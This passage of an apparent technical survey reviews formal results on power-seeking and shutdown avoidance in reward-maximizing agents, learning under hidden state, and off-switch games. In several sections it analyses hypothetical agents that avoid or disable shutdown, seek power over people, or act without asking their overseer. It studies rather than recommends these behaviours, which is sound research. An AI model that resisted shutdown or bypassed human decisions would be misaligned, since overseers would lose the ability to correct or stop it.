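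Proposition 6.9 applies this argument to a choice between two actions, a and a′, in a state s. Suppose the agent's options after a contain a copy of its options after a′. Then:

- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then for most reward distributions, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these two actions in s, then for most reward functions, a is optimal if a′ is.

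Both claims hold for every discount factor. The claim about POWER explicitly requires a′ to be irreversible.

Exact copies of all the agent's options are rare, so Theorem 6.13 compares only long-run behavior, for agents that maximize average reward (γ = 1). A long-run routine is the share of time that a policy eventually spends in each state, such as all its time in one room or half in each of two. Let D and D′ be two sets of routines available from the starting state. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and no routine in D or D′ shares a state with any routine outside them that could be uniquely best. Then for most reward functions, D contains a best routine if D′ does.

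Corollary 6.14 applies this to states where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. If it can reach a third, the tendency is strict.

Turner and colleagues point out that designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can't leave. Most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, so they also make it optimal never to enter the terminal state. In the hall example, the agent can settle in four places, and with independent uniform rewards, shutdown is the best choice less than a quarter of the time. In Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of long-run routines by staying alive, but only one by running into a nearby ghost.

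The theorem concerns where agents end up, not which actions take them there. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER averages the size of the rewards an agent could get, so a few very good outcomes can raise it without making an action optimal very often. POWER and optimality probability agree at a fork where each action leads to a separate set of routines and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

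### When the agent can return from every state

Differences in POWER shrink when the agent can undo its choices. Proposition 5.5 covers two states s and s′ that the agent can move between in a single step, with certainty, in both directions. If rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

As γ approaches 1, the difference disappears.

Turner and colleagues do not extend this to communicating MDPs, and we can't just apply the proposition to one pair of neighbouring states after another. In a one-way ring of rooms, for example, the agent can get from any room to any other but can never go straight back. The same reasoning works with travel times. The diameter D is the longest expected time the agent needs to travel between any two states by the fastest route.

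1. Subtract b from every reward, so that all rewards lie between 0 and c − b. This lowers every state's POWER by b and leaves the differences unchanged.
2. From s, the agent can travel to s′ and then continue as if it had started there. If the trip takes τ steps, discounting multiplies the value of everything after its arrival by γ^τ. The average of this factor is at least 1 − D(1 − γ).
3. The POWER of s is therefore at least 1 − D(1 − γ) times the POWER of s′.
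4. No state has a POWER above c − b, so the POWER of s′ exceeds that of s by at most D(c − b)(1 − γ). The same holds with s and s′ exchanged.

In a communicating MDP, all states therefore have equal POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1. When D = 1, the bound is the one in Proposition 5.5. The UCRL2 proof uses a similar argument, in which the diameter limits how much the values of two states can differ.

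For a warehouse robot whose environment has a diameter of 40 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference in POWER is at most 0.4 when γ = 0.99 and at most 0.004 when γ = 0.9999. In the hall example, the difference between a right-hand room and the terminal state is 1/6 for every γ, because the agent can't leave the terminal state.

The counting argument can still favour one action when the agent can undo its choices. Suppose a hall connects a cupboard and a workshop, and the agent can stay in the workshop but not in the hall or the cupboard. It can get from any of these states to any other, so they all have the same POWER in the limit. Yet if the agent maximizes average reward and rewards are independent and uniform, going from the hall to the workshop is optimal with probability 7/12, because the agent also has the option of staying there. A wrong turn in this environment delays the agent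 by a few steps, rather than determining everything it can do later.

### Shutdown as a pause

Operators may switch an agent off for repairs and restart it after, say, 100 steps on average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then by the travel argument, being off lowers the agent's POWER by at most 100(1 − γ), which is 0.01 when γ = 0.9999.

If someone always restarts the agent, Corollary 6.14 no longer implies that the agent tends to avoid the off state either, because staying off forever is not one of its possible routines. An agent that maximizes average reward loses nothing from a single pause of any finite length. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. The corollary implies that the robot tends not to stay there forever, but not that it avoids passing through.

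The agent may still have reasons to resist a pause. If it receives a reward of 1 per step while working and 0 while off, a 100-step pause removes 63% of its remaining discounted value when γ = 0.99 and 1% when γ = 0.9999. An agent that maximizes average reward could double its average by disabling the switch if operators would otherwise keep it off half the time. A 10% chance that nobody will ever restart it also lowers its expected average by 10%.

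The theorems also assume that the agent's reward function stays the same, but developers may change its goals during a pause. The machine would restart, but nothing would be left pursuing the old goal, so an agent with that goal could have the same reason to avoid the pause as to avoid permanent shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists preserving one's final goals among the commonly proposed *convergent instrumental goals*, which help to achieve a wide range of other goals. Whether a shutdown counts as reversible therefore depends on whether the agent keeps its goal as well as on whether the machine restarts.

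### Where the other assumptions enter

Turner and colleagues caution that most real tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They leave both cases to future work but expect their key conclusions to generalize.

A hidden state can eliminate the advantage of having more options. Suppose an agent can enter a terminal state or choose between two doors. Each door leads to a different room that the agent can never leave, and a hidden coin toss has already determined which door leads to which room. An agent that sees the coin can pick the better room, so the POWER of standing in front of the doors is 2/3. An agent that can't see it has an even chance of ending up in each room, whichever door it picks, so the average is 1/2, the same as in the terminal state.

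The tendency to avoid the terminal state can reverse. Suppose the reward is 0 in one of the three final states and 1 in the other two. If the 0 is in one of the rooms, the agent that can't see the coin expects 0.5 from the doors and 1 from the terminal state. It therefore prefers the terminal state in two of the three possible arrangements. The agent that sees the coin prefers it in none of them.

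When the agent can't fully observe the state, treating its belief as the state does not make the proofs apply. The proofs freely swap the rewards of different states. This isn't possible with beliefs, because there are usually infinitely many of them and the reward for each is an average of the rewards in the states the agent considers possible.

The counting also relies on the number of states being finite. Each reward function then has a finite orbit, so "at least as many" has a clear meaning. With infinitely many states, the orbit members favouring one action and those favouring the other may form infinite sets of the same size, in which case the inequality holds in both directions.

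The agent must also know where its actions lead. Turner and colleagues describe a state with an astronomically large number of actions, where one action leads to a first outcome, one to a second, and all the rest to a third. Another state has only two outcomes, each reached by half of the actions. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. An agent that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so for this agent the first state is worth only 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore also define POWER relative to the policies that the agent knows how to find. By this measure, the agent seeks power by going to the state with fewer outcomes.

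Finally, the theorems require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, and even slight randomness can prevent this. Suppose an agent can shut down permanently or work in either of two rooms, and the reward is again 0 in one of these three states and 1 in the others. If the agent can stay in the room it prefers, working is always at least as good as shutting down. But if it slips into the other room 1% of the time, working earns at most 0.99 when the 0 is in either room, while shutting down earns 1. Shutting down is then better in two of the three arrangements.

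The agent here prefers shutdown by only 0.01 per step, so a theorem that ignored small differences might still hold. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy, and they list "almost similar" sets of routines as a topic for future work.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its results apply to any procedure whose choices depend on a parameter, such as a training process that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. In that case, at least as many parameters favour B as favour A in every orbit, which is the set of permuted versions of a given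 parameter.

Their Theorem 3.6 gives a stronger result for several permutations. If n permutations each turn parameters that favour A into parameters that favour B, and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. This answers the 2021 paper's question of whether more symmetries mean a stronger tendency.

In a simplified version of Pac-Man, for example, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and surviving in four, so n = 2. With n = 1,000, at most one parameter in 1,001 could favour dying.

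A procedure doesn't have to be intelligent to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli show that a procedure that picks an outcome at random is retargetable, and so is one that chooses death only if a number from 1 to 6 is 1. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its parameter never affects what it does.

The theorem replaces an assumption about what the agent sees with retargetability, an assumption about how the agent's choices respond to changes in the parameter. Its permutations can act on observations as well as on states, so it can apply to partially observed environments, but only if someone first shows that the procedure is retargetable there. The procedure is not retargetable in the example with the hidden coin. An agent that maximizes expected reward without seeing the coin favours the terminal state in two of three arrangements, whereas retargetability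 would require at least as many arrangements to favour the doors as the terminal state.

The power-seeking in this theorem still depends on irreversibility. Surviving leads to the larger set of outcomes because a dead player can do nothing more. If the player came back to life after each death, choosing death would not rule out the cherry or the apple.

Turner and Tadepalli caution that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Training uses reward to adjust the network, but this doesn't guarantee that the resulting agent will pursue reward in new situations. Tarsney includes Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) among the power-seeking results whose assumptions about goals and decision situations are too specific to establish a general claim about instrumental goals.

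### Objections to the model of the environment

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the step from Corollary 6.14 to shutdown avoidance but doubts that the threat would last, because designers could change how they represent shutdown. In his example, they replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each correspond to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network.

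If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' argument then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose Dreamland has 997 states and there are three other states where the agent can settle. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, the best state is in Dreamland 99.7% of the time.

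Entering Dreamland is as irreversible as shutting down, so irreversibility alone doesn't make agents avoid a state. It forces the agent to choose between two sets of options, and the counting argument then favours the larger set.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognize that counting sheep in a thousand ways is hardly different from being off, then the number of states is a poor predictor of what it will do. The argument about shutdown would then fail, because it also relies on counting states.

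Tarsney's framework, which replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, gives defenders a way to accept the second possibility. In the tree, the agent's choices and chance events lead to an outcome. At each position, the agent has a set of available *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. One position gives at least as much power as another if its set includes every lottery available from the other. An agent that maximizes expected utility then finds the more powerful position at least as good, whatever its goals. If the agent cares only about outcomes outside Dreamland, all the sheep-counting states offer the same single lottery, and Dreamland gives it no more power than shutdown does.

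The decision tree can also represent the hidden coin. Both doors lead to the same even lottery over the two rooms, so having two doors gives the agent no more power than having one. This representation covers some cases of partial observability, provided the agent knows the relevant probabilities.

Tarsney treats survival as a special case. A destroyed agent can't affect the world, so only one lottery remains. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. Tarsney acknowledges that this assumption involves "a modicum of idealization". People may react differently to a machine that is running but idle than to one that is off, so the lottery that follows shutdown may not be available to the surviving agent.

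The argument also assumes that shutdown is permanent. If someone restarts the agent with the same goals, it can choose again, and how much power it lost depends on which outcomes became impossible or less likely during the pause.

### Objections to counting reward functions

Thorstad's other main objection, which would apply even if the model of the environment were perfect, is that an agent acts on the reward function it has, not on rearrangements of it. Facts about most members of an orbit are therefore "motivationally inert", in Thorstad's phrase, unless the agent could easily have had one of those other reward functions.

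Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values produces a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates more rearrangements that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He argues that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training and some capacity for moral learning could similarly come to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, and that this need not be a matter of luck.

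The objection is right that a majority of an orbit is not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that specifying one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard. Their counting result makes this difficulty plausible but can't establish how great it is, because that depends on how training selects goals, which their model doesn't include.

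Tarsney defends a more limited role for counting, as a way to represent ignorance. He considers agents whose utility functions are drawn from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utility functions and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He does not claim that real AI agents will have random goals, but he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

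Part of Tarsney's case doesn't need the assumption that all outcomes are alike. Suppose that one position includes all the lotteries of another and also lets the agent shift their probabilities slightly in every direction. Every expected-utility maximizer that isn't indifferent between all outcomes then strictly prefers the first position and would accept some risk to reach it. For example, if the first position is worth 0.9 to the agent and the second 0.5, the agent will accept up to a 44% chance of an outcome worth 0 to reach the first. Thorstad's objection to rearranging values doesn't affect this argument, because the argument uses the agent's actual values.

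The argument is limited because real options rarely include one another in this way, and most choices open some possibilities while closing others. One way to compare such options is to treat outcomes as interchangeable, as Turner and colleagues do with states. Tarsney proves that this approach implies a tendency to seek power in some further cases, but also that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

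In Tarsney's proof, an agent chooses between two powers. It can either rule out one outcome and leave the others equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that considers nine perfect and one terrible expects a utility of 1 from ruling out the terrible one and 0.92 from favouring a perfect one. An agent that values only one outcome expects 0.11 from ruling out another and 0.25 from favouring the one it values. Which power agents tend to choose therefore depends on whether they are easy or hard to please, even if each outcome is equally likely to be the one they care about.

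### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

An agent can avoid shutdown without taking power from anyone. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. According to this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain values to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He describes the move from shutdown avoidance to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as "premise shifting", because resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people might fail to stop an agent that already seeks to disempower them.

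Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. Their model includes only one decision-maker, so people can appear only as part of the fixed rules that determine the next state. An agent in the model could gain POWER by working with people or by overpowering them, and the definition of POWER doesn't distinguish between the two.

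Tarsney agrees that power is not always competitive. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggests, each has complete power over the order. Competition arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney expects the results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless their prospects were already very good or seizing it had serious downsides. If future AI agents instead live among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want, the results may be of little use for predicting their behaviour.

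## Planning and learning when the state is hidden

Apart from the results on general environments, most of the theorems so far assume that the agent sees the state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) points out that the best policy in an MDP depends only on the most recent state, so an agent that sees the state can ignore the past. Planning is also fast, because a computer given a full description of an MDP can find a policy that maximizes expected reward, or the chance of reaching a target, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the MDP's size).

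The agent loses both advantages when the state is hidden. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two states look the same but require different actions. A policy that always takes the same action after the same observation can't reach the target, so the agent needs either memory or random choices. Choosing randomly works because the agent can try again after a wrong choice. If a wrong choice led to a trap, each coin flip between the two actions would have a 50% chance of trapping the agent.

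### Planning with beliefs

An agent that knows its POMDP can plan by keeping a *belief*, a probability for each state given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · [Σ over s of P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)] / N.

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in s′. Dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

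Suppose a robot is in either the north or the south corridor of a building and assigns each a probability of 50%. Its sensor identifies the correct corridor 85% of the time.

1. The sensor reads "north". The robot's belief that it is in the north corridor rises from 0.5 to 0.85.
2. The robot drives through a junction, which leaves it in the same corridor with probability 0.9 and switches it to the other with probability 0.1. The belief falls to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78.
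3. The sensor reads "south". North now has a weight of 0.78 × 0.15 = 0.117 and south has 0.22 × 0.85 = 0.187, so the belief in north is 0.117/0.304 ≈ 0.38.

The belief summarizes the whole history, so the agent loses nothing by choosing its actions from the belief alone. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the fast methods for finite MDPs no longer apply.

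Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that computing a belief also requires perfect knowledge of the environment's dynamics, which a learning agent doesn't have. Many learning agents instead use a simpler summary, such as their last few observations and actions. A summary is as good as the full history if it is enough to predict the next reward and its own next value. A fixed window of observations generally doesn't meet this condition. For example, if a sign at the entrance to a long corridor shows which way to turn at the end, a robot that remembers only its last ten observations will have forgotten the sign by the time it gets there.

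### Why no program can plan optimally in every POMDP

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning with hidden state is *undecidable*, which means that no computer program can solve every case correctly, even with unlimited time. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), this is true even if the agent observes nothing. A plan is then a list of actions, and the question is whether some list reaches the goal with more than a given probability. A program can try longer and longer lists, but if none so far exceeds that probability, it can't in general determine whether a longer one would, because there is no limit on how long a successful plan might have to be. Planning with observations includes this case, so it is undecidable too.

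The problem becomes solvable if the plan or the agent's memory is limited, but it usually remains hard:

| Setting | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| Visible state | Possible in polynomial time |
| Hidden state, no limit on the length of the plan or the memory, no discounting | Undecidable |
| Hidden state, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is even harder than NP-complete |
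| Hidden state, limited memory | Decidable, but the result may be worse than the best policy with unlimited memory |
| Hidden state, no memory, random choices allowed | NP-hard |

*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that even deciding whether policies with small memory can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete.

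An agent that discounts future rewards can plan approximately by looking only a limited number of steps ahead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best plan for the first 459 steps loses at most 1% of the maximum possible value. But if each step has two possible observations, the plan must cover 2⁴⁵⁹, or about 10¹³⁸, observation sequences.

### The combination lock

These results concern agents that already know their environment. Learning an environment whose state is hidden is difficult for another reason, which *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a combination lock. Suppose the agent chooses between 2 actions at each of 20 steps. It starts in a good state and stays in one as long as it chooses correctly. A wrong action puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The good and bad states look the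 same until the end, when the agent gets a reward of 1 if it is still in a good state.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and each failure rules out only one. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 episodes on average to open the lock. If it could see the state, it would notice each mistake immediately and know that the other action was right, so it would fail at most 20 times.

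The agent can make all these attempts only because each episode begins with a reset. Without resets, the bad state is a trap, and an agent that doesn't know the combination has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of avoiding it.

### When observations reveal enough

The lock is hard because the observations contain no information about the state. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the environment to be *weakly revealing*, which means that two mixtures of states with no states in common never produce the same distribution of observations. A mixture assigns probabilities to states, such as an even chance of being in A or B.

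Even when every state produces a different distribution of observations, different mixtures of states can produce the same one. Suppose a light is always red in state A, always blue in state B, and equally likely to be red or blue in state C. C produces the same distribution as an even chance of A or B, so readings taken at a single step can't distinguish these two cases, even over many episodes.

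α measures how strongly the observations reveal the state. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the probability of each observation in each state. The corridor sensor, which is right 85% of the time, has an α of 0.7. A sensor that was right 51% of the time would have an α of 0.02, and a useless sensor would have an α of 0.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses optimism, as UCRL2 does. In each episode, it considers every weakly revealing POMDP that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, picks the one whose best policy has the highest expected reward, and follows that policy. Its regret over K episodes grows like √K times a polynomial in 1/α, the episode length, and the numbers of states, actions and observations. Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable, because as α approaches zero, the number of episodes that any algorithm needs in the worst case grows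 until it is exponential in the episode length, as for the lock.

Liu and colleagues extend their result to environments where one observation reveals too little about the state but m consecutive observations reveal it. However, they prove that an agent with A actions may then need on the order of A^(m−1) episodes, which is about a million with 2 actions and m = 21.

These bounds limit the number of episodes but not the computing time. With 2 states, 2 actions, 2 observations and 20 steps, a direct implementation of the algorithm would take about 10¹⁰⁴ operations, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues mention a 2022 planning method by Golowich and co-authors that takes only slightly more than polynomial time under a similar condition, but it requires the model to be known.

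Liu and colleagues' guarantees also require a reset after every episode. For POMDPs without resets, they cite a 2005 algorithm by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour that needs a number of samples exponential in a certain horizon time. No algorithm can guarantee low regret in every POMDP without resets, because fully observable environments such as Heaven or Hell are also POMDPs. An assumption about traps is therefore still needed, such as the weakly communicating condition, which makes finite POMDPs recoverable for agents with a growing horizon.

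### Passing the point of no return without noticing

An agent that can see the state may be able to avoid a trap by turning back before it is too late. If the state is hidden, the agent may not know when to turn back or whether it still can.

In one example, an agent is in a fishing boat above a waterfall. The four states are the upper, middle and lower stretches of the river, and the rocks below the falls. At each step, the agent either fishes, for a reward of 1, or rows upstream, for a reward of 0.

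- When the agent fishes in the upper or middle stretch, the boat has a 10% chance of drifting one stretch downstream.
- Rowing takes the boat from the middle stretch back to the upper one, or keeps it in the upper one.
- In the lower stretch, the current is too strong to row against. Whatever the agent does, the boat has a 10% chance per step of going over the falls.
- On the rocks, the reward is 0 forever.

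In clear weather, the agent can fish in the upper stretch and row back whenever it reaches the middle one. It earns about 0.91 per step and never goes over the falls.

In fog, the three stretches look the same, and the fish bite equally well in all of them. Suppose the agent starts in the upper stretch and fishes for ten steps without hitting the rocks. It then assigns a probability of 37.5% to being in the upper stretch, 41.7% to the middle and 20.8% to the lower, from which it can no longer return. Yet it has seen exactly what it would have seen if it had never drifted. If it starts rowing, it needs another 31 steps without hitting the rocks to be 99% sure that it turned back in time.

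An agent that knows the river can stay safe by alternating between fishing and rowing, because one step of fishing takes it no farther than the middle stretch. This earns 0.5 per step. If the agent instead fishes twice before each time it rows, it earns 0.67 per step at first, but each round has a 1% chance of taking it into the lower stretch, which happens after 100 rounds on average. Because of the fog, even an agent with a perfect model must choose between safety and higher reward.

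A learning agent has to discover where the current becomes too strong. Methods that explore only where a way back exists don't solve this problem, because they need to know where the agent is. The river satisfies Liu and colleagues' condition for m = 4, because a boat in the lower stretch tends to reach the rocks sooner than one farther upstream. The agent could learn the river by going over the falls many times if it were reset each time, but without resets it can get this information only by being wrecked.

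The difficulty is that the condition lets *future* observations reveal the current state. Liu and colleagues contrast it with the assumption that the agent can identify the state from its recent *past*. That assumption would let the agent recognize the middle stretch and row back.

### What a capable agent must know

Other theorems describe what a capable agent must have learned, and part of their conclusion still holds when the state is hidden. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can extract this model. "World model" has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but in this theorem it means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a) for all states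 and actions.

The theorem assumes that the environment is a finite, communicating MDP with at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent sees the state and doesn't randomize. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of a transition, the extracted estimate P̂ then satisfies

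|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048 when n = 201 and 0.0048 when n = 20,001. For rare events, the error can exceed the probability. With P = 0.001 and n = 201, the bound is 0.0033, so the agent may have no information about a danger that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.3. The agent can achieve its goal either by starting with action a and having the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or by starting with action b and having it open more than k times. Its first action therefore shows which outcome it is betting on. An optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 29 and on "at most k" from k = 30, and the point where it switches shows that the door opens about 30% of the time.

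An agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need such a model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy need not reveal anything about the value of P. They also tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The extracted models had a low average error, even though all the agents failed completely at some goals.

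### Why the proof needs a communicating environment

In a finite communicating MDP with a visible state, some policy returns the agent to state s from any state with probability 1. The agent can therefore make all 100 attempts, and its chance of winning each bet depends only on P.

Now suppose that each pull of a lever has a 30% chance of sending the agent into a trap and otherwise changes nothing. The agent can't fall into the trap twice, so it bets on "at most k" for every k from 1 upwards. For k = 0, it compares the probability of 100 safe pulls, 0.7¹⁰⁰, with that of 99 safe pulls followed by a fall into the trap, 0.7⁹⁹ × 0.3. The first is larger, so it again bets on "at most k". The procedure would therefore estimate the probability of falling into the trap as 0, as it would for any true probability below 1/2.

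Other goals could reveal more. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler bets that compare a run of successes with a run of failures. If an optimal agent judges that entering the trap on one pull is more likely than making four safe pulls in a row, but less likely than making three, the probability of entering the trap on each pull must be between 0.28 and 0.32. But neither paper proves that the full model can be extracted when there are traps.

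### What the theorem recovers when the state is hidden

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomize, as long as δ is below 1/2. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets wins at least half as often as the best agent, and its choice reveals nothing. With N attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, this is about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for agents that don't randomize.

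Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds when the agent receives only observations, provided the environment is finite and communicating. The bound holds even if every state looks the same, because the agent doesn't have to know where it is to win the bets. If it moves at random, it will eventually be in state s and take action a, as many times as necessary. No policy can do better, because the agent can't influence whether an attempt succeeds. The agent needs knowledge only to choose the more likely bet, which it does with its first action.

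The theorem therefore lets one recover the transition probabilities between the hidden states, but not which observations each state produces. It also doesn't show that the agent can tell which state it is in. As Cifuentes points out, the agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

Even this result requires goals that refer to the hidden states. If goals refer only to observations and all states look the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover from agents with goals that refer only to observations.

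The goals also have no deadline. Suppose a wrong action in the 20-step lock returned the agent to the start, which would make the environment communicating. An agent acting at random would take about 2 million steps on average to open the lock, which is perfect performance by the theorem's standard. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if the agent were penalized for taking time.

The communicating condition matters more here than in the original proof. An agent that sees the state can avoid traps, so it needs only one safe way back to s, but an agent that moves at random will eventually try every route, so there must be no traps within its reach. On the foggy river, the random agent would eventually hit the rocks, so the theorem doesn't apply.

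Other recent work studies what an agent must remember when the state is hidden. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems extract a model by giving the agent different tasks. If the agent sees only its own trajectory, anything it knows about the environment must be in its memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that low average regret under partial observability requires a memory that works like a belief. This proof also uses bets. An agent with low regret can't often choose the worse one, so its memory must distinguish situations in which different bets are clearly better. On the foggy river, for example, the safe schedule requires the agent to remember whether it last fished or rowed.

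## Deference and human feedback when someone cannot see everything

Hidden state limits what the agent can safely do on the foggy river. It can also limit the people who oversee an AI system, because they often see less than the system does. Designers rely on these people to switch a system off before it does harm and to judge its behaviour during training. The basic theorems about shutdown and human feedback assume that the people know what they are judging.

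### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be. It moves first, and the payoff to both players is:

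| Robot's choice | Human presses the off switch | Human lets the robot proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human's decision | 0 | U |
| Bypass the human and act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Without the human, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off.
2. If the robot waits, the human lets it proceed exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].
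3. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If U could be positive or negative, the average is strictly larger than both.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. This robot therefore gains from leaving its off switch working, whereas most reward functions in the power-seeking theorems favour avoiding shutdown.

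Step 2 of the proof relies on the human knowing the value U of the proposed action. If the human instead let the robot proceed with a fixed probability q, independent of U, waiting would be worth q · E[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would have no reason to wait.

The result can still hold if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if e is below 40%. But if the robot is certain that U is 10, any chance of a mistake makes it better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice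 depends on only five statistics.

### A machine that shares the human's goals but acts alone

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the machine also has private information, so that each player sees only part of the situation. The human is still rational, both players still receive the same payoff, and asking the human still doesn't reduce it.

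In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The machine has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the machine knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if nobody runs the code, and otherwise:

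| Version (seen by the human) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. A human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so they refuse. A human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and the human decides as before, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies.

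The machine acts alone because a human with version 1.0 would refuse legacy code that would have helped them. The human doesn't know the value of the proposed action, so step 2 of the original proof fails. Acting alone can still do harm, because the machine also runs legacy code on version 2.0, where doing so loses 1.

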